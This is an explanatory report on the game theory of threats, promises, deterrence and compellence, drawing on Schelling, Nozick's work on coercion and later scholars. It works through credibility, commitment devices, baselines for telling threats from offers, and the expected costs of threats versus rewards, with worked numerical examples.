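# Threats and promises, deterrence and compellence as forms of commitment

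## What are threats, promises, deterrence and compellence?

Threats and promises influence another party by committing one side in advance to a response. A threat commits that side to punish the other for not doing as asked, and a promise commits it to reward the other for doing so. Either can be used for deterrence, which means keeping someone from starting something, or compellence, which means getting someone to do, stop or undo something. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed most of this vocabulary between 1956 and 1966 while considering wage talks, foreign aid and nuclear war, but it applies just as well to everyday situations, such as a parent with a child on a beach.

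Threats, promises, deterrence and compellence all rest on commitment. A party commits itself when, before the other side chooses, it binds itself to an action or ensures that it will be worse off if it departs from that action. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) held that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". This is surprising because keeping options open would seem to be an advantage, since a party can always ignore the ones it does not like. Schelling used the sale of a house to show how this works.

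A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so he won't believe the buyer if he swears to go no higher than $16,000. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then cost him $24,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and the seller can work this out. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale will accept that price. The buyer gets the price he wanted by making some of his own choices more expensive, but he also risks losing the house. If the seller refuses out of spite, the buyer must pass up a house he would happily have bought at $17,000.

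### A threat in a two-move game

The bet is an unconditional commitment because it fixes the most the buyer will pay, whatever the seller does. A threat is a conditional commitment. Schelling's smallest example has two players, Row and Column. Column first picks I or II. Row sees the choice and then picks i or ii. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
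|---|---|---|
| Row answers i | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row answers ii | 0, 0 | – |

Row has no reason to answer II with ii, so the empty cell never matters.

Backward induction solves such a game by first working out what the last player would do after each possible earlier move, and then what the earlier player would choose, knowing this. If Column has picked I, Row picks i, because it gives Row 1 and ii gives 0. If Column has picked II, Row again picks i and gets 2. Column therefore expects 2 from I and 1 from II, and picks I, which leaves Row with 1.

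Row would like to announce that it will answer I with ii. If Column believed this, it would face a choice between payoffs of 0 and 1 and would pick II, which gives Row 2. But Column has no reason to believe it, because once Column has picked I, carrying out the threat would lower Row's payoff by 1 and could no longer influence Column's choice. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that when the only value of a threat or promise lies in influencing someone else's choice, there is no general reason to expect a player to carry it out after that choice. A threat is credible when the target believes it because the threatener could not, or would not want to, do otherwise when the time comes. Row's threat is not credible, since Row could do otherwise and would want to.

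Row needs a way to change the game before Column moves. Row could make i unavailable after I, or arrange to pay a fine of more than 1 for answering I with i. The fine would leave Row with less than 0 from i, so ii would become the better reply. Column repeats the induction, finds that I now yields 0 and II yields 1, and picks II. Row collects 2 and never pays the fine. The commitment must depend on Column's move, because an unconditional pledge to play i would leave Column free to pick I, and an unconditional pledge to play ii would rule out the outcome Row wants. Schelling's formula was that an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of reaction.

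Game theorists took some time to formalize this. Their basic solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. Row's bare threat meets this condition. If Row plans to answer I with ii and II with i, Column does best with II, and Row, who then never has to act on the threat, has no reason to revise the plan. Reinhard Selten refined the concept for dynamic games, according to the background paper for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann. Selten's refinement, subgame perfection, requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out Row's bare threat, since ii is a poor reply once Column has chosen I. Myerson traced the link between Selten and Schelling to a 1964 paper in which Selten remarked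 that Schelling had raised questions about commitment that the prevailing theory assumed away.

The threat need not hurt Column more than it hurts Row. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa had thought this was necessary for a threat to be plausible, and Schelling answered with a second version of the game, in which carrying out the threat is far worse for Row and Column still gives way. His argument holds only if Column is sure to understand and calculate correctly. Schelling conceded that if the other side might make a mistake, a party that would lose heavily by carrying out its own threat may do better not to make the threat.

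### Ways to commit

Collins writes in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a current teaching text, that a commitment must be irreversible and observable to the other side. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) uses a cautionary example from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which Soviet planners build a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if there is any atomic explosion on their territory, but fail to tell the Americans.

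The bluntest way to commit is to remove an option. Armies have burned bridges behind them, and Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. Slantchev illustrates the gain with a model of a crisis in which each of two sides can escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each loses 5; if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1; if neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium he finds most realistic, each side escalates one time in five and can expect −0.2. A side that first visibly makes it impossible for itself to hold back gains 1, because the other side must then choose between losing 1 and losing 5. Schelling borrowed the term "last clear chance" from accident law to describe the final opportunity to avoid mutual harm. A successful commitment leaves that opportunity to the other side, just as a driver who is visibly going too fast to stop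 leaves it to the other driver.

A party can also stake its reputation. An insurance company that threatens to sue over a car accident is more believable than a private motorist, in Schelling's view, because the company must also consider later accidents. Myerson shows how this can work even between two selfish players with no outside audience. In the first round, each can gain 20 by exploiting a friendly partner. In the second, they can settle into a good pattern worth 50 to each or a bad one worth 20. If both understand that exploitation in the first round leads to the bad pattern in the second, a player who exploits the other gains 20 but then loses 30, so neither does it. The punishment is credible because a player who expects hostility does best by being hostile too.

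Delegation is a third way out of the difficulty. A purchasing agent cannot offer more than $16,000 if that is all the board has authorised and the board cannot meet again for several months. A threatener can hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the other consequences. Slantchev's example is a president who tells a foreign government that he would love to sign, but that Congress would never ratify the terms. The foreign government has to believe him, and Slantchev notes that a leader used to totalitarian rule may not accept that Congress can constrain a president.

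Finally, a bargainer can commit himself through a contract with a third party, as the house buyer does with his bet. This commitment is vulnerable because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that reaching them all would cost too much.

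He found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. If the words "cross my heart" bound everybody absolutely, bargaining would come down to who said them first. If the two sides were bargaining by post, their binding letters might cross, and there would be no sale. Real commitments are less clear-cut, and often only one side has a good way to make one.

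### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling used "threat" only for announcing an act that the speaker would prefer not to carry out, and suggested "warning" for announcing one that the speaker would carry out anyway. Someone who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would call them anyway, but if she says that she will shoot and would rather not, she is making a threat. A warning needs no commitment, only evidence that it is true, and when it works, both sides avoid an outcome that neither wants. If someone commits herself to an act before telling the other side, her message is a warning too, because by then she has every reason to carry out the act.

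A promise to reward someone can lack credibility for the same reason as a threat to harm them. A borrower who already has the money would rather keep it, and a lender who foresees this does not lend. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of corporations, along with the right to sue. Although no firm wants a lawsuit, one that could not be sued could hardly make a credible promise, so it would struggle to borrow or to sign a contract. A kidnapper who would like to release his victim cannot rely on a court in this way. The victim would gladly promise silence, but neither of them can make that promise binding. Schelling suggested that the victim give the kidnapper material for blackmail, by confessing to something shameful or by doing something shameful on the spot.

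A threatener has to make a sacrifice if the threat fails, whereas a promiser has to make one if the promise works. People can disagree about whether a given commitment is a threat or a promise, because "better off" and "worse off" depend on which course of events is used as the baseline.

### Four combinations

Commitments differ in whether they are threats or promises and in what the party making them wants from the other side. Combining these two distinctions gives four cases.

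| | To deter (do not start) | To compel (do, stop or undo) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A parent who is enjoying the beach tells a child that the family will go home if he throws sand. | A union tells an employer that its members will strike, and go without pay, until wages rise. |
| Promise | A grandmother offers a teenager $500 on her 21st birthday if she has never taken up smoking. | The owner of a lost dog offers $200 for its return. |

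Slantchev illustrates all four combinations with North Korea's nuclear programme. The United States could threaten to cut off economic aid or to strike power plants, or it could promise investment. It could use either a threat or a promise to keep the programme from starting (deterrence) or to get North Korea to dismantle it (compellence). He argues that in practice threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence, largely because of timing and who has to move first. His example of an awkward combination is a promise to send the Soviet Union economic aid for every year in which it does not attack Western Europe. The payments would never end, and they might strengthen the Soviet Union.

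### Where the terms come from

The theory of commitment began with foreign aid, though it is known as a product of the nuclear age. The historian Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces it to Schelling's years as a government economist. Schelling joined the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, in 1948, and later spent three years in Washington reviewing aid proposals for the White House. Economists at the time held that when a single buyer faces a single seller, theory cannot predict where in the acceptable range the price will fall. Schelling had seen how negotiators settled this in practice. American officials who were free to get the best deal they could tended to give way, whereas their partners could see that officials bound by an act of Congress had a firm position.

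He set this out in 1956 in "An Essay on Bargaining", which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. He extended it to military conflict after a summer in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where much of American nuclear strategy was developed.

The word "compellence" came later, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966). Schelling observed that English had "offense" as a counterpart to "defense" but no obvious counterpart to "deterrence". He rejected "coercion" because it includes deterrent threats as well, and "intimidation" because it does not focus enough on the particular behaviour that the threatener wants. "Compulsion" would have worked, except that its adjective is "compulsive". He settled on "compellence" as the best he could do.

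In *Inter-Nation Influence* (Singer, 1963), the political scientist J. David Singer had already used a rival pair of terms, "persuasion" for getting a state to act and "dissuasion" for getting it to abstain. Schelling, who cites this work, liked the nouns but objected to the adjective "persuasive", because a "persuasive" threat sounds like one that convinces, whatever its purpose. He also credited Singer with a finer division, based on whether the target is already behaving as desired and whether it would continue if left alone. If it would "probably" continue, a further inducement can still be worthwhile.

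Singer's pair of terms allows for rewards. "Deterrence" fits rewards less well, because Schelling adopted its dictionary sense of preventing action by fear of the consequences, and a reward such as a grandmother's $500 doesn't cause fear. This report follows Slantchev's wider usage, in which promises as well as threats can deter.

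## What makes a conditional commitment a threat and not a promise?

A gang leader tells a shopkeeper, "I will burn down your shop unless you pay me $500." The shop is worth $20,000. If the gang would otherwise have left the shop alone, refusing costs the owner $20,000 and paying costs him $500. Both choices leave him worse off, so the sentence is a threat. If the gang was going to burn the shop anyway, refusing changes nothing and paying leaves him $19,500 better off, so the same sentence is a promise to spare the shop. Any statement of the form "I will do A unless you do B" can be either a threat or a promise, depending on the baseline against which the listener's two possible outcomes are compared.

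Wording is a partial clue to whether a conditional commitment is a threat or a promise. *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions* (van Rooij and Franke, 2012) points out that "you will give me your wallet or I will punish you severely" is a natural threat. "You will not give me your wallet or I will reward you splendidly" is logically equivalent to the promise "if you give me your wallet, I will reward you splendidly", but it sounds odd, and a listener who makes sense of it at all tends to hear the reward as a punishment.

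### Schelling's two attempts at a definition

Schelling first tried defining a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes. This works when the promise stands alone. A criminal who might otherwise kill a witness is glad to have a binding promise of silence. It fails when a promise supports a threat. Suppose a government threatens to hunt down spies at any cost and promises immunity to those who come forward. With the threat in force, a spy is glad of the promise. But the threat would not work without the promise, so the government would not have made it, and the spy would have been better off with neither. (Schelling proves the point with a small game, which belongs with the later discussion of why threats need promises.)

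He then tried defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release, as a creditor can with a debt. The target of a threat has no such power over the person making it. Van Rooij and Franke, drawing on the philosophers Searle and Vanderveken, similarly observe that a threat creates no obligation. If Jones threatens to punish Smith for giggling and Smith giggles, Smith has no claim to the punishment and will not insist on it.

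Schelling saw that timing complicates this definition. A spy who could renounce his immunity in advance would do so, because the government would then see that its threat could not work. The definition also fails when an irrevocable act has the effect of a promise. Someone who throws his only weapon into the sea has in effect promised not to shoot, but the other side can neither enforce that promise nor release him from it.

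Schelling concluded that "threat" and "promise" are best treated as names for different aspects of one tactic, "selective and conditional self-commitment". When the parties have more than two options each, a plan for responding to the other side will probably contain some of both. We can use the other party's interest to distinguish them only in certain simple cases.

Klein and O'Flaherty's *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* (1993) treats conditional commitments as moves in a game, and van Rooij and Franke refer to this account when they describe a commitment as pruning a game tree. The listener first does B or refuses, and the speaker then does A or holds back, so there are four possible endings. "I will do A unless you do B" rules out the ending in which the listener refuses and the speaker holds back. Listeners usually also understand that the speaker will not do A if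 they comply, which rules out another. In the two remaining endings, either the listener does B and the speaker holds back, or the listener refuses and the speaker does A.

Threats and promises must meet the same three requirements: they must be credible, they must benefit the speaker, and they must be efficacious, meaning that they give the listener enough reason to comply. For a threat, van Rooij and Franke combine the last two into one condition: both parties must prefer compliance without the punishment to refusal with it. For a promise, both must prefer compliance with the reward to refusal without it. If the reward is just that the punishment is withheld, the two conditions are the same. The parties' preferences between these two outcomes therefore cannot show whether the speaker has made a threat or a promise.

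### Three candidate baselines

Philosophers have worked on this problem mainly to define coercion, and most of their discussion goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". They contrast threats with "offers", which include promises and ordinary proposals to trade. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes the two baselines Nozick distinguished. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. Another candidate, here called the no-influence baseline, is what the speaker would do if it could not influence anyone's behaviour.

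The gang is one test case. For the other, suppose a mill has been selling flour to a bakery at $10 a sack and now says it will stop deliveries unless the bakery pays $12.

| Baseline | The gang will burn the shop unless the owner pays | The mill will stop deliveries unless the bakery pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | A threat at first, a promise once fires are routine | A threat, if deliveries at $10 are routine |
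| Moral | A threat | A threat only if the mill has a duty to deliver at $10 |
| No-influence | A threat | A threat if the mill would rather go on delivering, otherwise a warning |

The statistical baseline favours habitual wrongdoers. If the gang has burned a shop every week for years, a fire is what normally happens, and sparing a shop for $500 counts as an improvement. Nozick illustrated this problem with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says he will not beat him tomorrow if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing, which is an offer when compared with a normal morning.

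In the mill example, the statistical baseline makes it too easy to count a proposal as a threat. According to a university handout titled *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer. An earlier handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), raises a similar doubt about one of Nozick's own examples, in which an addict's regular supplier says he will hand over the drug only if the addict beats somebody up. Nozick thought this contained a threat to withhold the drug, whereas the same proposal from a stranger would be only an offer. According to the handout, however, the regular supplier may simply have changed his terms, like a shop that raises the price of bread after a year.

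In the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory, as Schelling describes it, a threatener changes the "zero point", which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. He doesn't demand a particular outcome, but expects this change to move the eventual agreement in his favour.

Under the moral baseline, the gang is making a threat however often it burns shops, because the owner has a right not to have his shop burned. Whether the mill is making a threat depends on whether it has a duty to deliver at $10, for instance under a contract. This seems reasonable, but it means that people must settle what the parties owe each other before they can recognise a threat. Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected that it turns a question about coercion into one about prior rights. The moral baseline also misses threats to do things that the speaker has a right to do. Kiener describes someone who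 threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, so some defenders add that the speaker must not tie a legitimate act to an improper demand. Opponents cite a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer may be fully justified, but most people would still call this a threat.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him. This handles the slave's case correctly, but the bakery prefers flour at $10, so every price rise again looks like a threat. Kiener notes that Daniel Lyons objected to giving the recipient's preference this role.

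Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most accounts since Nozick explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. The no-influence baseline instead depends on what the speaker would have reason to do if it could not influence anybody. A gang without influence would gain nothing by burning the shop and would risk arrest, so its statement is a threat even after years of fires. The baseline has to exclude influence over other people as well as the owner, since a gang might burn one shop to frighten the rest of the street.

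Suppose that flour costs the mill $8 a sack. If the mill has no other customer for the flour, it earns $2 a sack at the old price of $10 and would rather keep delivering, so it is making a threat. If another bakery will pay $11, the mill would stop delivering at $10 anyway, so it is giving a warning, along with an offer to sell at $12. The mill's words are the same in both cases, and so is the bakery's loss of flour if it refuses. Only the mill's alternatives differ, and the bakery may not be able to see them. A mill without another customer therefore has a reason to invent one, because the bakery might refuse the higher price if it knew the truth.

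### Threats as speech acts

In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Schiller argues that a speaker who makes a threat is trying to get the listener to accept that the game has changed. In his example, Biggs is standing over the last slice of pizza, which is worth 5 to him, and Wedge wants it too but is across the room. Left alone, Biggs will take it. Wedge says that she will punch him if he does, which would give him −10. If Biggs accepts that this is now the game, he leaves the slice. If a third person, Luke, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke conveys the same information but does not control the punch. Schiller therefore counts Luke's statement as a warning, because it informs Biggs about a game already under way instead of changing it.

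Threats need not sound like conditional statements. Schiller imagines a group choosing a film. One member, whose choice has lost the vote, says "I'm going home." She is threatening the others if she means that she will leave unless they give way, but making an announcement if she has just remembered that she left the oven on. Leaving the demand unspoken also allows a threatener to deny having made one.

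Schiller's baseline is the game that both sides already accept. He says that if, by convention, whoever takes the last slice gets punched, and Biggs ought to know this, Wedge would not be threatening Biggs by mentioning it. This baseline has the same problem as the statistical one. If every shopkeeper on a street knows the gang's rates, the gang's collector would count as reminding them of the rules rather than threatening them.

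Schiller also describes a case he does not settle. A man crossing a rope bridge believes he will push off anyone who tries to cross from the other side. He realises that the person about to step onto the bridge doesn't know this, and tells her. He is giving her information, as in a warning, but he has yet to decide whether to push. It is unclear whether he is reporting a firm position or creating one. The no-influence baseline would settle the case if we knew his reasons. If he would push her even if his words could not keep her or anyone else off the bridge, he is warning her.

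### The definition used here

This report uses the no-influence baseline. A threat commits the speaker to treating the target worse than the speaker would if it could influence nobody, and a promise commits the speaker to treating the target better. This baseline fits Schelling's requirement that a threatener would prefer not to carry out the threatened act, and it does not require the parties to agree about rights or what is normal. It also identifies the harms that someone would prepare only in the hope that others will give in, which is why a policy of refusing threats is worth considering later.

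The definition has the uncomfortable result that the slave owner's proposal counts as a promise, because he would beat his slave anyway. This does not excuse the proposal, since whether something is a threat is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Zimmerman, as Kiener reports, argued that an offer can also be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other party from something better, as when an employer offers badly paid work while preventing someone from finding a job elsewhere. The slave owner's promise is coercive in much the same way.

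In one case that the handout on Nozick marks as disputed, an employer would close its factory anyway if its workers voted for a union, but announces this before the vote to sway it. By the definition used here, the announcement is a warning, because the employer makes it to influence the vote but has other reasons for closing. Nozick took the same view of a teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail. An employer who does not care either way is harder to place. The handout calls its announcement a threat, but this employer would lose nothing by closing, so it lacks the reluctance that makes commitment necessary.

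The point in time at which one asks what the speaker would do also matters. A gang might give the job of burning the shop to an arsonist who enjoys fires, who would then burn it whether or not this influenced anybody. This counts as a threat only if one considers what the gang would have done before it took any step to influence the owner. A person who has always been vengeful took no such step, so if he wants revenge for its own sake, his announcement is a warning, although the target may be unable to tell him from someone who is pretending to be vengeful.

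### The status quo as a baseline

Distinguishing deterrence from compellence also requires a baseline, but here the baseline is what the target is already doing, not how well off the target is. If the bakery buys all its flour from the mill, a threat to stop deliveries if it buys elsewhere is deterrent, because it aims to keep the bakery from starting something new. A threat to stop deliveries unless the bakery pays more is compellent, because it demands a change, even though the threatened punishment is the same.

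A demand to stop an action already under way has features of both compellence and deterrence. Suppose a company is felling a forest and local villagers threaten to block the road unless it stops. The company would have to change course, as in compellence, but the villagers want it to leave the next tree standing and can wait to see whether it does, as in deterrence. They are compelling the company to stop if the felling is one continuous activity, but deterring it from felling another tree if each tree is a separate act. This report classes a demand to stop as compellence because the target must change what it is doing.

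Two sides can also disagree about which date sets the status quo. Suppose an employer cuts wages in January, and in February the union threatens to strike unless the employer restores them. The union may regard December's wages as the status quo and see itself as defending them. The employer thinks the status quo is the January wage, so it sees the union as trying to compel a raise. The employer then threatens to dismiss anyone who strikes, and believes that it is the one deterring.

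The simplest convention treats whatever the target is doing when the threat is made as the status quo. By that standard, the union's threat is compellent and the employer's is deterrent, but this does not show that the employer was entitled to cut wages. The convention doesn't settle the matter when the sides disagree about what the target is doing. If two countries patrol an unmarked border and each believes the other's soldiers have already crossed it, each may order the other to withdraw and see its own threat as defending the existing line.

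## Why does a successful threat cost nothing, and when is that untrue?

Schelling observed that promises are expensive when they succeed and threats are expensive when they fail. Suppose a landlord would gain $10,000 if a tenant moved out early. He could promise her $4,000 to go, or he could commit himself to suing her if she stays, which would cost him $8,000 in fees and win him nothing. If she leaves because of the promise, he owes her $4,000, but if she leaves because of the threat, he doesn't have to sue. If she stays, the promise costs him nothing, but the threat commits him to spending $8,000 on the lawsuit.

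Which is cheaper depends on how likely she is to comply. Let q be the probability that the target complies, G the gain from compliance, c the cost to the threatener of carrying out the punishment, and b the reward. On average:

- a threat is worth qG − (1 − q)c
- a promise is worth q(G − b)

Both include the expected gain, qG, so only the expected costs differ. A threatener expects to spend (1 − q)c on punishment, and a promiser expects to spend qb on rewards. The threat is therefore cheaper when q is greater than c/(b + c). For the landlord, this break-even point is 8/(4 + 8), or two-thirds.

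| Probability that the tenant leaves | Average value of the threat | Average value of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $8,200 | $5,400 |
| Two-thirds | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 40% | −$800 | $2,400 |

The promise never loses money if the reward is smaller than the gain, but the threat loses money when q is below c/(G + c), which is about 44% here.

The break-even point assumes that the tenant is equally likely to leave whether the landlord uses a threat or a promise. If she isn't, each formula has its own probability. A promise that works 90% of the time is worth $5,400 to the landlord, more than the $4,600 from a threat that works 70% of the time, even though 70% is above the break-even point.

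The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that, because of this asymmetry, promises become more attractive compared with threats as the chance of success falls. Governments can afford to enforce laws with threats because most people obey the laws anyway. Suppose 980 of a town's 1,000 drivers stop at red lights, and the town spends $200 to prosecute each of the other 20, or $4,000 in total. Paying every law-abiding driver $5 would cost $4,900, and nearly all of it would go to people who would have stopped without being paid.

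By the same reasoning, promises should be more useful between hostile states, or between criminals, than within a well-ordered country. This reverses the common view that rewards only suit people who trust each other. Baldwin thought that people tend to overestimate their chances of influencing others, which would lead them to make too many threats. He also pointed out that a successful threat is hard to see because nothing happens, while a successful promise leaves a visible payment, so observers may underestimate how much domestic order depends on threats. These were all hypotheses that he had deduced or borrowed from other disciplines, and he had not tested them on political cases.

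### Excessive promises and excessive threats

A landlord who promises the tenant $4,000 to leave, when she would have left for $3,000, wastes $1,000 if the promise works. If he instead threatens a large lawsuit when a small one would have frightened her enough, he wastes nothing when she leaves, because he never has to sue. Schelling even said that, for deterrence, a threat cannot be too large unless its size makes it hard to believe. A threat of prison for overtime parking would be larger than necessary, but if it kept everyone from overstaying, nobody would go to prison.

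According to Baldwin, a bigger threat is more likely to succeed, so the threatener is less likely to have to carry it out and loses less by making it. A bigger promise is also more likely to succeed, but this makes the promiser more likely to have to deliver. People who are unsure how the other side will respond will therefore tend to make smaller promises and bigger threats. He noted that this reasoning assumes that size doesn't affect credibility, which is questionable.

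Slantchev gives an example in which the size of a threat does affect its credibility. Suppose the United States threatens to destroy Moscow, a city of ten million, if the Soviet Union invades a small country of one million. Soviet leaders would probably not believe the threat, so making it so severe would not make it more effective.

A very large threat can also make matters worse if the target defies it. Schelling warned that an enemy who faces all-out retaliation for any transgression, and decides to transgress anyway, has every reason to begin with an all-out attack. Similarly, hanging thieves may prevent some thefts, but it gives those who steal anyway a reason to kill the witness, since the penalty for murder is no worse.

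Dividing a threat into smaller ones can reduce both problems. Schelling's example is a donor government that threatens to end all aid if the recipient misuses it. Ending the aid would hurt both governments so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. If the donor instead cuts aid a little for each small misuse, it can carry out the threat a few times without great harm to itself, and the recipient learns to expect the cuts. This works only if both the punishment and the forbidden behaviour come in small steps.

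### Must a threat hurt the target more?

The formula for a threat includes the harm that punishment would do to the threatener, but it does not compare this with the harm to the target. Luce and Raiffa's rule that a threat must hurt the target more than the threatener also fails in an everyday case that Schelling mentioned, a threat to smash an old car with a new one. The owner of the old car must choose between giving way and having his car smashed, and the value of the new car doesn't affect his choice.

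Slantchev makes the same point with a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States has blockaded Cuba, and the Soviet Union decides whether to send its ships through. If it does, the United States must fight or back down.

| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ships respect the blockade | 2 | −2 |
| Soviet ships run the blockade and the United States gives way | −15 | 5 |
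| Soviet ships run the blockade and the United States fights | −10 | −5 |

The United States would lose twice as much in a war as the Soviet Union would. But if the ships run the blockade, the United States will fight, because it prefers −10 to −15. The Soviet Union can foresee this, so it is choosing between −2 and −5, and it respects the blockade. It does not need to compare its own losses with American ones.

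American losses still affect whether the threat is credible. If the United States lost only 8 by giving way, it would rather give way than fight, and the Soviet ships could sail through. The United States would then need a penalty for giving way, like Row's fine, and the more a war would hurt it, the larger this penalty would have to be.

Schelling considered what happens if the parties cannot choose how large a penalty to attach to their commitments. In one of his games, Column needs a penalty of more than 4 to make its threat credible, and Row needs more than 3. If the only penalty available is 3.5, only Row can make its threat credible. Yet the "hurt more" rule would have excluded Row, not Column, because carrying out either threat would hurt Row more than Column.

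### One punishment, many targets

A threatener whose target complies still has the means to punish and can use them to threaten someone else. In *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) call this advantage the multiplication effect and illustrate it with a dictator who rules six billion people with a single bullet. Everyone values their life at 1,000, and the dictator demands from each person an effort that costs 999. Nobody wants to be the one who gets shot, so everyone obeys. A dictator who used rewards would need six billion of them, one for each person who obeyed.

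A stock of one punishment can make many people obey, even when they all know it can be used only once. Suppose an inspector can close only one of ten factories. Closure would cost a factory's owner 100, and obeying the safety rules costs 60. The inspector announces that she will visit the factories in alphabetical order and close the first one that breaks the rules. The owner of factory A would rather lose 60 than 100, so she obeys. The owner of factory B can predict this, so he knows the inspector will still be able to close his factory, and he obeys too. The same reasoning applies to each owner through factory J. Together, the ten owners spend 600 to avoid a punishment that would have cost one of them 100. To get the same result with rewards, the inspector would have to pay each owner at least 60, or 600 in all. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest prove the general result that one punishment can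 give n separate targets the same incentive as a reward n times as large.

This works only if the targets cannot act together. If all ten owners defied the inspector, she would close factory A, and their total loss would be 100 instead of 600. The owner of A would bear all of it, so he will not join in unless the others compensate him. The other nine would save 540, so they can easily afford to. But once factory A has closed, they have no reason to pay, so the owners need a binding promise among themselves before they can defeat the threat.

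If the inspector instead chooses at random among the factories that break the rules, the owners may not need an agreement. A lone violator would certainly lose 100, so each owner obeys if he expects the others to. But if he expects even one other factory to break the rules, he does better to break them too, because he then faces an average loss of 50 instead of a certain cost of 60. If all ten break the rules, each has a one-in-ten chance of closure, an average loss of 10. Universal obedience and universal defiance are therefore both stable, and a small change in what the owners expect of each other can turn one into the other.

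Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest use this to explain riots. A few police officers can control a large crowd as long as each person expects to be the only one who steps out of line. When someone breaks a window and others join in, the police can arrest only a small share of the rioters, and everybody can see this. Curfews help the police by making it harder for people to coordinate.

In their model, an inspector with limited means does worse if she punishes the whole group for any violation. Suppose she fines the factories 100 in total whenever any of them breaks the rules, and splits the fine equally. An owner who breaks the rules alone pays only 10 of that fine, which is less than the 60 he saves. Every owner therefore breaks the rules.

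When all the targets defy a threat at once, the threatener has to use its only punishment on one of them and gets nothing from the rest. An average compliance rate can hide this danger. Compliance averages 90 percent if one target in ten refuses each year, which the threatener can plan for, but also if every target obeys for nine years and all refuse in the tenth.

The multiplication effect can also benefit people with little power. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest suggest that it helps justify legal aid, the public funding of poor people's lawsuits. A fund that could pay for only a few cases lets thousands of people threaten to sue, and most of them never have to.

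A threatener can also threaten one target repeatedly with the same punishment. In another of their examples, a criminal threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless its owner pays him $90. She pays, and the next day he comes back with the same demand. If she pays again, she will have spent $180 to save a $100 painting, and she would have done better to let him destroy it on the first day. Someone who pays a reward no longer has the money to offer again, so a promise does not expose the other side to this risk.

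### Threatening with a probability

A bigger threat does not help if the target will defy a threat of any size. This can happen if the target never received the message, has already committed itself, or cannot comply, or if the threatener has misjudged what the target wants. Schelling showed that a threatener who faces this risk can do better with a fractional threat, which is a commitment to punish with a probability below one.

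In his example, the target first complies or defies, and the threatener then punishes or holds back. Each cell gives the threatener's payoff first and the target's second.

| | Target complies | Target defies |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener holds back | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Threatener punishes | 0, 0 | −Y, −X |

Without a threat, the target defies and the threatener gets 0. Suppose the threatener commits to punishing defiance with probability π. A target that defies gets 1 if it escapes punishment and loses X if it doesn't, so its average payoff is (1 − π) − πX. A target that complies gets 0. The threat therefore works only if the average payoff from defying is below 0, so π must be greater than 1/(1 + X). If X is 4, the threatener must punish with a probability above 0.2.

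Let P be the probability that the target will defy even a threat that ought to work. With probability 1 − P, the target complies and the threatener gains 1. With probability P, the target defies, and the threatener then loses Y with probability π. The threat is therefore worth

1 − P − PπY.

The threatener should choose the lowest π that still makes compliance worthwhile, because any higher π only adds to the threatener's expected loss. If Y is 9 and P is 0.2, a certain threat is worth 1 − 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.0, which is worse than making no threat. A threat with π just above 0.2 is worth about 1 − 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.44.

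| Probability of defiance despite the threat (P) | Value of a certain threat | Value of a threat with π just above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | −2.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | −3.00 | −0.12 |

With these payoffs, a threat that is certain to be carried out if it fails is worth making only if P is below 0.1. A fractional threat, which would be carried out only with some probability, is worth making until P reaches about 0.36. Above that, no threat is worth making.

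This seems to contradict Baldwin's view that an uncertain threatener will make a larger threat. Whether a larger threat helps depends on why the threat might fail. It reduces the risk of defiance if the threatener does not know how much punishment the target is willing to bear, but if the message might get lost, it only makes failure worse.

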